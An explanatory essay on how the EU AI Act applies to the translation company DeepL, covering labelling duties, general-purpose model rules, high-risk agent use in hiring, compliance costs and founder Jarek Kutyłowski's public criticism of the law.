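# Jarek Kutyłowski on the EU AI Act and its burden on European startups

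## What the AI Act asks of a company like DeepL

Jarosław (Jarek) Kutyłowski is the founder and chief executive of DeepL, a machine translation company in Cologne and one of Europe's best-known AI firms. In 2025 he criticised the AI Act, the EU law that sets duties for AI according to the risk of its use, saying that "the easiest way would be not to have an AI Act". Whether his criticism is fair depends partly on the Act's requirements for a company like DeepL, which vary with what the company sells.

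DeepL grew out of Linguee, an online dictionary, and dates its founding to 2017. Kutyłowski ran its technology for years before he became chief executive in 2019, according to Porta Polonica's *“A grounded visionary”. DeepL founder Jaroslaw Kutylowski*. The company trains its own language models and has more than 200,000 business teams as users, according to DeepL's *Helping Businesses Fully Solve Language with AI*. Lewin (2024), in *DeepL founder Jarek Kutyłowski on how to have an edge in AI*, reported a staff of nearly 1,000 and a $300 million funding round that valued DeepL at $2 billion. By September 2026, the company was cutting a quarter of its jobs and concentrating on business customers, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Übersetzen mit eigenem Tonfall* (2026). DeepL is still privately held, and Kutyłowski defended the advantages of private ownership in Tech.eu's *DeepL boss* (2026).

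In early December 2026, the product menu on DeepL's website has four entries: Translator for text, a writing assistant called Write, Voice for live speech, and Integrations with other office software. In November DeepL (2026) added Aure, a voice translation model that it calls its most lifelike yet. The menu has no separate entry for the AI agent DeepL introduced in 2025, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks on a user's instruction. The site advertises "DeepL for AI agents" and the use of DeepL inside Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude.

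### How the Act is built

The Act classifies AI by what people use it for. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk uses are lawful but carry heavy duties. They include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI that serves as a safety part of a regulated product. The third level covers systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots and image generators. Everything else is minimal risk, and the Act imposes almost no duties on it.

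Duties also depend on a company's role. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system in its work. DeepL is the provider of its translator, and a bank that uses it to translate contracts is a deployer. An American rival that sells translation in the EU has the same duties as DeepL, because a provider's duties don't depend on where it has its headquarters.

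At every level of risk, providers and deployers must take measures to support the "AI literacy" of their staff, which roughly means that people who work with AI should understand what it can do and where it fails. The July 2026 amendment softened this duty. Companies previously had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy as best they could; now they must support its development but need not guarantee any particular level. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the changes marked in the text of the law.

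A separate set of rules covers *general-purpose AI models*, the large models that can do many different tasks and that other companies build products on. These rules apply to the model itself, however people use it.

Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, a figure that Geekweek Interia's *Unia rozszerza zakazy w AI Act. Twórcy deepfake'ów zostaną ukarani* (2026) repeated when the newest ban took effect. For breaches of the transparency duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is whichever amount is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million therefore risks at most €300,000 for a transparency breach, while a firm with the same turnover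 but too many employees for the category risks up to €15 million. The EU's definition of a medium-sized enterprise stops at 250 employees. DeepL is probably about three times that size even after the job cuts, so the lower maximum does not apply to it.

The dates come from the original law and from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026. The amendment delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for listed uses and by 12 months for regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a reference page on the changes.

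| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight of the nine bans; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI output by systems already on the market before August 2026; the ninth ban, on sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
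| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

As of December 2026, the Act's most demanding rules, those for high-risk systems, do not yet apply to anyone, but the rules most likely to cover DeepL's own products are already in force.

### Text translation

Two of the transparency duties in Article 50 of the Act apply to providers. Under Article 50(1), they must ensure that people are told when they are interacting with an AI system. Under Article 50(2), they must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format and make a means of detection available.

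Article 50(1) does not apply to DeepL's translator, because people don't hold conversations with it. The European Commission lists automated translation tools among the systems outside the article's scope, along with spam filters and recommender systems.

Article 50(2) is harder to interpret. A translator plainly generates text, but the article exempts a system that "does not substantially alter the input data or the semantics thereof". This can be read either way, because translation replaces every word of the input, which looks like a substantial alteration, but tries to preserve the meaning. The Commission went by meaning and put "AI-generated translations of text" on its list of exempt edits, alongside grammar correction and spellchecking. *EU AI Act update*, from the law firm Stephenson Harwood, also lists translations among the exemptions.

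This was apparently a late change. The draft guidelines of May 2026 treated AI translation as a substantive change to content, according to Bluente's *Does AI-Translated Content Need a Label Under the EU AI Act?*, a vendor's blog post. If Bluente read the draft correctly, a translation company had reason until 20 July to prepare to mark all its output. The duty began to apply to new systems thirteen days later, while systems already on the market had until December. The answer is still not strictly final, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading.

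DeepL's customers may have a labelling duty of their own. A deployer that publishes AI-generated or AI-manipulated text to inform the public on matters of public interest has to label it, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility. One of the Commission's examples of exempt text is an AI-supported translation of a human-written article after human review. This suggests that a translation can count as AI-generated or AI-manipulated text, since otherwise it would not need review to avoid the label. A newspaper that publishes raw machine translations of its political coverage should probably assume that it has to label them.

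### Writing and speech

The Commission's position is less favourable to Write than to the translator, because Write does two things that the Commission treats differently. Correcting grammar and lightly polishing style are exempt, but summarising is not, and neither is rewriting that "changes style, structure and meaning" beyond minor correction. DeepL advertises Write as a tool to improve a text and adapt it to an audience, and adapting a text may or may not be exempt.

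The guidelines conflict on whether a more formal version of a user's email needs a mark if the facts stay the same. In the example just quoted, the duty to mark applies only if the rewriting changes style, structure *and* meaning, so on that wording the email needs no mark. Under the general rule elsewhere in the guidelines, editing goes beyond the exception once a material change affects "meaning, style or intent", and on that wording the email does need one. The Commission calls for a case-by-case assessment, which is awkward for a product that handles such requests automatically. The duty also applies to each output separately, so the same tool may have to mark one paragraph but not the next.

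A narrow exemption for business applications covers strictly technical output that only a limited, pre-defined group of professionals sees and that never leaves the company. It will rarely help. An email to a client, for example, does not qualify because it leaves the company.

Whether live voice translation needs a mark depends on the form of the output. Translated captions in a video meeting are text, so the exemption for translated text should cover them, and the guidelines separately exempt transcriptions of conversations. The Commission's list of things that a provider must mark includes the synthesis of realistic speech in a specific person's voice, which covers a translated voice that imitates the speaker. Voice products seem to be heading towards translation that keeps the speaker's own way of talking, and the headline of the Rhein-Zeitung article on DeepL promises translation "with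 your own tone of voice". The guidelines have no example of a translation spoken in a neutral synthetic voice, which is neither translated text nor an imitation of a specific person.

A further exemption may cover both kinds of speech. Content generated in real time can go unmarked if people consume it immediately without recording, storing or sharing it, marking is not technically feasible, and listeners know they are hearing AI. A notice at the start of the call would meet the last condition. But people often record meetings, and a recorded meeting no longer qualifies.

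If a customer then publishes a recording of its chief executive appearing to speak fluent Japanese, it may also have to label the recording as a deep fake. The legal definition depends on whether the audio would falsely appear authentic to the audience, and does not require intent to deceive.

### Is a translation model a general-purpose model?

The duties for general-purpose models would also apply to DeepL as a maker of models. The Act defines these models as having "significant generality" and being able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb. A model generally counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and if it can generate text, audio, images or video, as summarised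 in CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

That amount of computation is modest by now. A common approximation puts training at six operations per model parameter per unit of training text, so a model with 8 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 2 trillion word-pieces:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²³

DeepL runs an Nvidia supercomputer of the GB200 generation, and a full system of that type should reach the threshold in days. So the threshold probably does not exempt DeepL, and whether the rules apply depends on how general its models are.

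The guidance could support either answer. The law firm Freshfields notes that a model limited to a narrow task such as speech transcription does not count as general-purpose, even above the threshold. Translation seems similar to transcription, since each input has one correct kind of output. But Freshfields also notes that the Commission regards the ability to generate language as a strong sign of general-purpose capability, and generating language is all a translation model does.

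Whether the definition covers a DeepL model would depend on what the model can do, regardless of how the company markets it. DeepL would have a good case that the definition excludes a network trained from scratch on pairs of translated sentences and able to do nothing but translate. The case would be much weaker for a large language model that DeepL adapted for translation but that could still summarise a contract or draft a letter. Customers could use either model through the same text box without noticing the difference. Exclusion would be harder still to argue if a single model served the translator, Write and the agent.

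If DeepL's model counted as general-purpose, the company would have to prepare documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of its training data. The classification would also change who supervises DeepL. National authorities enforce most of Article 50, but the Commission's AI Office takes over when the same company provides both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

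### When a customer sorts job applications with the agent

Of DeepL's products, agents have the most disclosure requirements. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an agent that can interact with people must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it acts. If the provider cannot tell in advance whether the agent will interact with outsiders, it must build in disclosure for every situation where that is reasonably likely. Trained employees who knowingly use an internal assistant may not need the notice, but a supplier who receives an email from the agent does. Where DeepL only supplies translation to ChatGPT or Copilot, the company that markets the assistant is the agent's provider and has this duty.

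None of this makes the agent high-risk, but a customer's use of it can. A manufacturer might receive several hundred applications in six languages and use DeepL to read them. Translating the letters should not count as high-risk, because the Act exempts tasks that only prepare an assessment, and recital 53, part of its explanatory preamble, gives the translation of initial documents as an example. If the personnel department then tells the agent to rank the candidates, the agent becomes high-risk. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the exemption for preparatory tasks no longer applies. A listed system always counts as high-risk when it profiles people, and ranking applicants by their personal qualities is profiling.

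Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a system if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The manufacturer would therefore take over the provider's duties, including risk management, technical documentation and the formal conformity assessment. As the deployer, it would also still have to assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and inform the applicants. DeepL would no longer be the provider of that system, but it would have to give the manufacturer documentation and technical access. It can avoid this obligation by stating clearly beforehand that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system.

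One sentence in the terms of use therefore moves most of the burden from DeepL to its customer. This protection is limited, because the law bases a system's intended purpose on the provider's advertising as well as its instructions. If DeepL promoted the agent to personnel departments as a way to screen applicants, DeepL itself would be the provider of a high-risk system. The law is less clear when the provider sells a general office agent and does not mention hiring. Article 25 does not settle whether a single typed instruction changes the purpose of such a product, and companies have until December 2027 to clarify this.

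### What Kutyłowski has said on record

Kutyłowski's statements on record about the Act date from 2025, though he had discussed the subject earlier. In March 2023 the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) hosted him for a 32-minute webinar on the legal requirements for AI and the consequences of the EU's "regulatory offensive", but its published description lists only the topics, not his views. The 2024 interview with Lewin covers competition, hiring and training data but not regulation. *Insights from DeepL's Founder on the evolution of AI and language translation*, Startups Magazine's account of his appearance at London Tech Week, doesn't mention regulation either. It covers his comments on precision, scarce hardware and a stock market listing, for which he thought it was too early.

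The German press adds little. Porta Polonica quotes him from *Stern* in 2023 and the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* in 2024, on which languages to offer and on his confidence that AI will prove useful. The 2026 coverage is mainly about other subjects. Euronews' *DeepL-Chef* (2026) covers live translation, and the Tech.eu interview covers European sovereignty and private ownership. His criticism of the Act therefore predates the amendment and the guidelines of July 2026. When he made it, the Commission had not yet said whether translation companies would have to mark everything they produce.

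## Trust as a European advantage

Kutyłowski would prefer Europe to regulate AI less, but he thinks European AI companies have an advantage because customers trust them. He explained why in three public conversations in 2025.

In May, Katharina Meyer interviewed him on stage at *re:publica 25* (2025), a Berlin conference on digital society. She asked about data protection, EU regulation and trust in AI in one question, and he answered only the part about trust. He said that society and customers demand it and that the technology has to follow. He expects trust to matter more as AI grows more powerful, because people will use it for more valuable work. Someone can quickly check a translated email before sending it, but someone who signs a machine-translated contract without checking it depends entirely on the machine. He concluded that different uses need different rules. He spoke in German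 and the English version is an interpreter's, so it isn't clear whether he meant legal rules or a company's own.

Although this resembles the AI Act's own approach, the Act leaves his email and his contract almost equally unregulated, because it doesn't list the translation of business contracts as high-risk, whether or not anyone checks the result. The trust he described has to come from the quality of DeepL's work. He had made a similar point in 2024, when he told Lewin that a business can't rely on a tool that gets two emails right and fails catastrophically on the third.

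In a June interview with Atomico, a venture capital firm that has invested in DeepL, he connected trust with AI's autonomy (*Atomico Presents*, 2025). People still supervise most of what AI does, he said, but in the coming years it will do more on its own, and developers will have to limit it without restricting its abilities too much. He credited Europeans with "thinking a little bit further" about the consequences of technology, and cited DeepL's customers in health care and banking as evidence that companies can benefit from this. One company's customers are weak evidence of how Europeans think, especially as American software companies also sell to hospitals and banks.

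In *Jarek Kutylowski, CEO and founder at DeepL* (Johnson, 2025), Kutyłowski said at Slush, a start-up conference in Helsinki, that European customers recognise DeepL as a European company and that this helps it sell there. He had seen a strong correlation between where DeepL was based and where its customers were. A simpler explanation could be that Europeans work across more languages than Americans do and so have more use for a translator. He didn't want to rely on the home market, though. DeepL expanded to Asia before the US, and he said that a technology company has to aim for global markets.

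### Trust and legal clarity

When a bank asks for an audit report before it buys translation software, the supplier has to earn the bank's trust. A law creates trust when people rely on a product because they know the authorities would punish its maker for cutting corners. Legal clarity means a company knows in advance what it may do, which helps the company even if its customers have never heard of the law. A popular law can still be unclear. DeepL had to wait until July 2026 to learn whether it must mark its translations, but this lack of clarity probably didn't make its customers trust it less.

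Kutyłowski's remarks are about the trust that customers demand. Re:publica had also advertised his views on "Regulierung als Chance" in its programme entry, *Jaroslaw Kutylowski*, and translated this as "regulation as an opportunity" in its announcement, *#rp25 Speaker Jarowslaw Kutylowski* (2025). On stage he described no such opportunity, and said that regulation tends to push companies towards other markets.

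He didn't credit the AI Act with creating trust or clarity in the Atomico interview, the Slush interview or the German television interview *Jaroslaw Kutylowski (DeepL) im Interview über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI)* (2025) either. He may have done so elsewhere, but that would fit poorly with Table.Media's *The easiest way would be not to have an AI Act* (2025), which reports that he considers the law a hindrance.

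His company, DeepL, comes closer to giving the Act some credit. On a support page about its servers, DeepL reassures customers that it is headquartered in Germany and "therefore subject to" both the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The reassurance is weak, because both laws also apply to DeepL's American rivals in the EU.

Corina Apachiţe praised the Act in an interview with Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts. She said that it creates a reliable regulatory environment for the car and transport industry and that companies which comply strengthen trust in their products, though she also saw concrete challenges. The difference between the industries may explain some of her disagreement with Kutyłowski, since a law firm can have a bilingual colleague read a sample of DeepL's translations, but a driver can't inspect the software that controls the brakes.

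### "The first step is to build"

Atomico's interviewer also asked Kutyłowski how founders should approach the ethics of AI. He replied that their biggest responsibility is to move fast, build companies and compete with the big firms outside Europe. He said ethics is important, but Europeans can't join the discussion about using AI for good until they have AI products of their own, so "the first step is to build."

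The strongest objection is that some design choices are hard to reverse after launch, so the people who built the product have settled much of the ethical discussion before it starts. A developer can't easily remove the influence of particular texts from a model already trained on them. Customers who have organised their work around an agent that acts without asking may refuse a version that asks first.

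DeepL's own history supports the objection. The company says in its advertising that it has been committed to security and data privacy since its 2017 launch and that both were central to the product's design. If that is right, it dealt with at least one ethical question before it had any customers. By Kutyłowski's account, the founders left the question of how to make money until later. DeepL now calls its compliance "a huge part of the value" for large businesses. Kutyłowski's answer is also hard to reconcile with his praise, in the same interview, for Europeans who think ahead about consequences.

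Building first still has some merit. People can easily change a new technology while they know little about its effects, but changing it is harder by the time they understand them. This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, has no general solution, and rules written too early can address the wrong danger. Kutyłowski may also have meant only that Europe needs an industry to have influence. A country that buys all its AI abroad can accept or refuse a product but has little say in its design.

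Building a company gave Kutyłowski influence. In November 2025 he joined the German Chancellor's Strategy Group for Technology and Innovation, which DeepL (2025) described as the Chancellery's highest advisory body on those subjects. He said he would represent the AI industry's perspective there.

But Europe has also shaped the debate without leading the industry. Magnus Brunner, the European commissioner for internal affairs and migration, said in April 2026 that he was "flattered" by the resemblance between the AI Act and SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI, according to Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook*. If the resemblance isn't a coincidence, Kutyłowski was wrong to say that Europeans can't take part in the conversation before they build.

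### Does the law create trust?

Brunner was in San Francisco to defend the Act against the charge that it stifles innovation. He argued that AI needs "guardrails" before people will trust it, and that rules also give businesses some security. He said Europe has one AI Act for 450 million people, while the US has no federal law for its 340 million and leaves regulation to the states. He conceded that Europe can be slow and inflexible and should learn from American flexibility.

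Having a single law doesn't guarantee the legal clarity he associates with it. The white paper *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), based on interviews, found that the Act overlaps with EU rules on medical devices, machinery and financial services. Small and medium-sized companies often struggle to work out which rules apply to a particular use and how to show that they comply with all of them. A start-up that makes diagnostic software, for example, may not know what it has to do to comply with both the Act and the medical device rules.

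Bertelsmann Stiftung's full study, *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, argues that clear responsibilities and consistent procedures would strengthen both trust and competitiveness. This is a recommendation and doesn't measure whether trust rises. Some critics of EU regulation also accept that law can provide clarity. *Europas digitale Innovationskraft im regulatorischen Korsett*, published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the governing Christian Democrats, warns that high fines deter companies from new business models. But it praises the EU's framework for product rules, which it says gives companies legal certainty without slowing innovation. The AI Act borrows much of its design from that framework.

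Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, said that trust was decisive when the Commission chose to propose the Act. Nikolay (2024) gave the example of a system that prepares court decisions and is biased against an ethnic minority. A defendant is not the supplier's customer and can't choose another supplier or ask to see an audit report. A bank that buys translation software can do both, so the argument for creating trust by law is much weaker for DeepL's customers than for the people whom AI systems judge.

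EU officials expect the law to create this trust through enforcement. Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reported in October that officials say the law protects people because companies must assess and reduce risks or face large fines and even bans. Nobody can yet observe the effect for high-risk systems, since the duties covering them begin in December 2027.

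The GDPR has applied since 2018, so it gives a better idea of what a strict law can do for a company's reputation. On its sales page *Secure and compliant Language AI for business communication*, DeepL calls the GDPR one of the strictest privacy laws in the world and advertises its own compliance. Companies rarely advertise what their customers don't care about, so DeepL presumably thinks the law helps it win trust. American law can serve the same purpose. DeepL advertises its compliance with HIPAA, the US law on medical data, to health care companies.

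A law can also reassure the customers who buy while delaying others. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports on a study whose headline finding is that such rules hold back large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *3 Jahre ChatGPT eine Zwischenbilanz* suggests that the same difficulty gives European developers an opening to build models that fit local laws and routines better. It infers that ChatGPT fits these only partly because German businesses use it unevenly, but a lack of skills or of good uses could also explain that.

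### What security certificates cover

Business customers concerned about data safety can already look at DeepL's security audits. In 2025, shortly before it introduced its agent, the company obtained a C5 Type 2 attestation. C5 is a catalogue of security criteria for cloud services, written by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. A Type 2 audit covers 114 criteria, according to DeepL, and examines for at least six months whether the safeguards work in practice. Audit firms issue these attestations, as *BSI C5 Attestation Type 1* (2026) from the German cloud company centron shows, although DeepL calls its own a recognition from the Federal Office. DeepL also meets ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2, two widely used security standards.

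None of this required the AI Act, but other laws create much of the demand. DeepL says organisations in Germany's highly regulated industries need C5 Type 2, so a hospital that asks for it is probably following rules that apply to hospitals. Kutyłowski presents the trust of hospitals and banks as a European strength, and that trust seems to rest partly on how they are regulated.

The certificate also covers only part of what he means by trust. An auditor who checks encryption and access rights doesn't check whether DeepL has translated a liability clause correctly, or whether its agent might email the wrong supplier. Someone who signs a translated contract without reading it gets little help from C5 or the AI Act, and has to rely on DeepL's record and any liability the company accepts. The Act would add more protection if a customer used the agent to rank job applicants, because its high-risk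 duties would then protect the applicants, who have no say in which software is used.

### A German company on American servers

In 2026 DeepL weakened its appeal as a European supplier by changing where it processes customer data. Until 20 May it used only its own servers in Germany and Iceland. Since then it has also used Amazon Web Services (AWS), and by default it may process texts in the EU, the US or Japan, according to Herbig, in *DeepL*. Customers who object can keep their subscription only until the end of the billing period, and no later than 31 December 2026. Herbig points out that the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American cloud companies even when the servers are in Europe. DeepL justified the change by citing its global growth and the performance customers expect.

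Customers can still buy some of the old protection. DeepL's *Security and data residency whitepaper* lists single-region storage and processing as a paid add-on. In Europe, the company keeps the encryption keys outside AWS unless customers supply their own, which they must do through AWS. The C5 attestation still covers some services and regions, including the AWS site in Stockholm.

Sifted's *'Europe is a digital colony'* (2026) quotes an apparent user who had chosen DeepL over American services only because it was a German company on German infrastructure under German law. "That reason no longer exists," the user wrote. One anonymous complaint doesn't show how many customers left, but other evidence suggests the concern is common. In a Proton survey, four out of five European consumers said they consider whether a company uses European technology, according to TechSpot's *Many Europeans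 would avoid companies that rely on US tech firms* (2026). Proton sells European alternatives to American services, so it has an interest in that result, and consumers may not act on what they tell a pollster. Airbus, though, is moving 70 critical applications from AWS to the French provider Scaleway to keep sensitive data out of reach of US law, according to Stanciuc's *Airbus moves critical apps off AWS to a French cloud* (2026).

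DeepL's move fits what Kutyłowski said at Slush about aiming for global markets, but the company gives up some of the advantage he described in the same conversation. The AI Act has little bearing on the dispute, because it doesn't require a translation company to keep its customers' texts in Europe.

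## How he says regulation slows companies and their customers

In May 2025 Kutyłowski said that regulation pushes companies towards other markets, and in June that it makes DeepL's customers less willing to adopt AI. Start-ups usually complain instead about the cost of compliance, which is a heavier burden for a small company than for a large one.

### Other markets

On stage at re:publica, Meyer asked Kutyłowski what innovation requires. He called money the most important question at the start, because a company with enough of it can get the hardware. He said Europe's extra bureaucracy doesn't stop anyone from building a company there, and gave DeepL as an example. But the more regulation a company faces, he said, the more it will probably turn to other markets, where progress is easier. He added that an AI company has to keep up all the time or it falls behind.

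He didn't name the AI Act in this answer. His remark about speed is an argument against regulation only if compliance takes time away from development, which he didn't say but seems likely for a small team. In *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a legal tech company describes an additional round of compliance and legal review, "which simply takes time".

It is also unclear what turning to other markets means. A company that moves its headquarters to Texas but still sells in the EU keeps its duties under the Act, as the lawyer Whittaker pointed out in *EU AI Act* when discussing an early survey of start-ups. It avoids them only by selling elsewhere instead, or for a time by selling elsewhere first. Some companies do sell elsewhere first. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) reports that, according to health care companies, inconsistent rules already delayed their entry into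 the EU and made the US a more attractive first market. The Act's high-risk duties didn't apply then and still don't, so this supports what Kutyłowski said about regulation in general more than it supports a complaint about the Act.

The survey Whittaker discussed, the *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), covered 113 start-ups in six EU countries and 15 venture capital firms. They judged a draft of the law more than a year before its adoption. About half of the start-ups expected it to slow their AI development, and around 16% expected it to help their business. The share considering leaving the EU or giving up AI is 16% in the summary but around 12% in the main text. This may only be a difference in counting, since start-ups could tick several answers. Eighteen companies would be 16% of the 113 start-ups but less than 13% of the 142 answers.

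The figure combines companies that might leave with companies that might stop working on AI, and it is much easier to consider moving than to move. Almost three quarters of the investors expected European AI start-ups to become less competitive, but that is only about eleven firms. The organisers were AI associations and start-up centres that wanted a lighter law.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a newer paper, found no sign that German start-ups with high-risk products had raised less money than others. But its funding data date from July 2024, the month before the Act entered into force, so they can't show how investors reacted to it.

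In a survey by the trade association ACT, nearly 60% of developers in the EU and the UK reported delayed launches. According to Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, apparently about the same survey, a third of European developers had removed or downgraded features, largely because of data handling and safety checks, while 60% had not. This supports Kutyłowski's view that regulation slows companies down, but it is weaker evidence about the AI Act, because the British companies in the survey have no such law at home.

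### Why DeepL went to New York

DeepL has itself turned to another market. It opened its first American tech hub in New York under a new chief technology officer, Sebastian Enderlein. DeepL gave customers and talent as its reasons, and noted that no other city has as many Fortune 500 companies. It also said it could now "move even faster", which resembles Kutyłowski's remark about easier progress, but it credited the city's energy and business connections and didn't mention regulation.

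A company announcing an expansion would be unlikely to say it was escaping German rules, so this omission proves little. More importantly, the hub doesn't reduce DeepL's duties under the AI Act as long as the company sells in the EU.

Bloomberg reported in late 2025 that DeepL might also list its shares in the US in 2026, at a valuation of up to $5 billion. By then, DeepL had appointed an interim finance chief who had helped take another software company public in New York. It has remained private so far. A listing would give DeepL access to American capital, but it would also add American reporting requirements to its European ones, which would be an odd choice for a company trying to escape bureaucracy. Customers and capital explain both plans better than regulation does, and Kutyłowski himself had put financing first.

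### The €200,000 estimate

In March 2025, Sifted's *German startups rally behind new government's bid to water down AI Act* reported that compliance could cost a start-up €200,000 a year and take more than 12 months. In the same article, Kutyłowski said he was encouraged by the incoming German coalition's openness to innovation, if the coalition did intend to loosen the Act. He did not comment on costs.

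Both numbers come from the study by Kilian and colleagues. They interviewed 23 organisations about the technical standards for high-risk systems. The organisations had 5 to 4,000 employees and included the French model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. Some companies expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff and to use 10–20% of the management's time. A medical technology company expected certification to cost more than €200,000, and legal tech companies expected €200,000 to €300,000 a year. Most of the companies thought they would need 12 months to meet a single standard, even with outside help.

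So €200,000 is a rough forecast for providers of high-risk systems, a limit that Sifted's summary leaves out. The companies were also guessing at the cost of meeting unfinished standards. None of the study's backers had much reason to understate the cost. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association, which represents AI companies, and runs CertifAI, which tests AI systems. Jäck works for the policy institute of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm.

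Still, the estimate is plausible. Research for the European Commission in 2021 put the cost for a company with 50 employees at €216,000 to €319,000 for one product in the first year, according to the appliedAI Institute for Europe.

DeepL's reported revenue in 2022 was about €54 million. If DeepL and a start-up with a revenue of €1 million both had to pay €200,000, the shares of revenue would be:

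€200,000 / €1,000,000 = 20%

€200,000 / €54,000,000 ≈ 0.4%

DeepL's compliance costs would probably be higher. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the study on the OECD's AI website, calls €200,000 the starting point for small and medium-sized companies and expects "significantly larger sums for corporates". Costs also grow with the number of high-risk products, as a German service provider complained in the 2022 survey. But compliance would have to cost DeepL €10.8 million a year to take 20% of its 2022 revenue, so the point about small companies still holds even if the cost is far from fixed.

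For start-ups that earn almost nothing, it makes more sense to compare the cost with the money they have raised. The median German AI start-up has raised between €1.4 million and €2.4 million in total, depending on its risk class. One year of compliance at €200,000 would use up 8–14% of that.

An appliedAI Institute study of 628 German AI start-ups gives an idea of how many would face such a bill. The institute used language models to classify the start-ups' products from public descriptions, and its legal experts then reviewed the results. Excluding 69 unclear cases, 25% of the start-ups had at least one high-risk use, 26% had only transparency duties and 48% had almost no duties. Among start-ups that work with generative AI, which are more like DeepL, only 12% were high-risk.

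The institute concluded that the Commission had been wrong to expect 5–15% of AI applications to be high-risk. This doesn't follow, because the Commission's estimate was about applications, while the institute classified each start-up by its riskiest application. The start-ups had about four applications each. If every high-risk start-up had only one high-risk application, these would make up 6–7% of all applications, which is within the Commission's range. A quarter of German AI start-ups might still have to pay for high-risk compliance, which is a large share.

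The Act offers small companies some relief. They can use simpler technical documentation and pay lower fees, and they get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out products under a regulator's supervision. Member states must also offer them training and answer their questions. The appliedAI Institute finds it unclear how much money this will save. The organisers of the 2022 survey objected that start-ups intend to grow and so must plan from the beginning for the rules that apply to larger companies.

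Kutyłowski does not argue any of this, and it partly works in DeepL's favour. If compliance takes 20% of a small rival's revenue and 1% of DeepL's, the Act protects DeepL from new competitors. Companies in *Simplifying European AI Regulation* report that customers increasingly prefer large, established providers because they expect those providers to comply. That preference could help DeepL against a new translation start-up, but it would also help Microsoft and Google against DeepL.

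### Hesitant customers

His second argument is that regulation weakens demand for AI. In June 2025 he told Atomico that the AI Act raises questions for every AI company, though companies like DeepL may be good at handling them because AI is at the core of their business. But he said their customers become less willing to adopt AI, so the market develops more slowly than it might outside Europe. He didn't say what the customers were afraid of or how many had held back. He implied, but didn't say, that a slow home market puts European AI companies at a disadvantage.

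By the autumn he sounded less sure that companies could handle the Act. In an interview for *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, he called the Act's definition of high-risk systems and the accompanying duties "neither understandable nor feasible to implement". He also accused legislators of shifting responsibility onto developers, and saw legal uncertainty in how the Act divides duties between providers and deployers. That last complaint has some basis in DeepL's case, because customers can turn its agent into a high-risk system by the way they use it.

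The AI Act places few duties on a customer who only wants translations, so a bank that rejects an AI translator because of the Act has probably overestimated what the Act requires. Clearer guidance could win the bank back without changing the law, although a customer who wants to screen job applicants would still face real duties.

The interviews for the Bertelsmann study suggest that customers hesitate. Maria Zerhusen, head of research at the recruitment software company Empion, said that many users are afraid of breaking the rules later on. The entrepreneur Carsten Kraus described client meetings at which people had no idea what they were allowed to do. He said a corporation like Daimler has a department for such questions, but a smaller firm doesn't know whether it can legally use, for example, a camera in the EU that stops a machine when it recognises a worker's facial expression. Tiplu,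 a medical software company, sees tenders that require the supplier to promise that its product meets all legal requirements that may apply now or in the future.

This is the best evidence for Kutyłowski's argument, but it has limits. The study rests on 15 interviews and a workshop, and most of those who described hesitant customers were suppliers. The German AI Association supported the study, and Kilian co-wrote it, so it isn't fully independent of the €200,000 estimate. The companies blamed other EU data laws as well as the AI Act. Zerhusen also said that Empion wasn't losing deals, because it had learned to address its customers' concerns. Their hesitation still takes Empion effort, and perhaps time, to overcome.

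Start-ups in Europe use AI less than those in the US, but adoption figures don't show why. In the ACT survey of October 2025, half of start-ups in the EU and the UK actively used AI, compared with nearly two thirds in the US. If the AI Act were the main cause, British start-ups should be ahead of those in the EU, but the published comparison combines the two. *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Meyers, 2025) cites a much lower Eurostat figure for businesses of all types, 13.48% of European firms, from January 2025. None of the Act's duties applied before February of that year, so the Act could have contributed to that low figure only through worry about future rules, and many of those firms had probably never heard of it.

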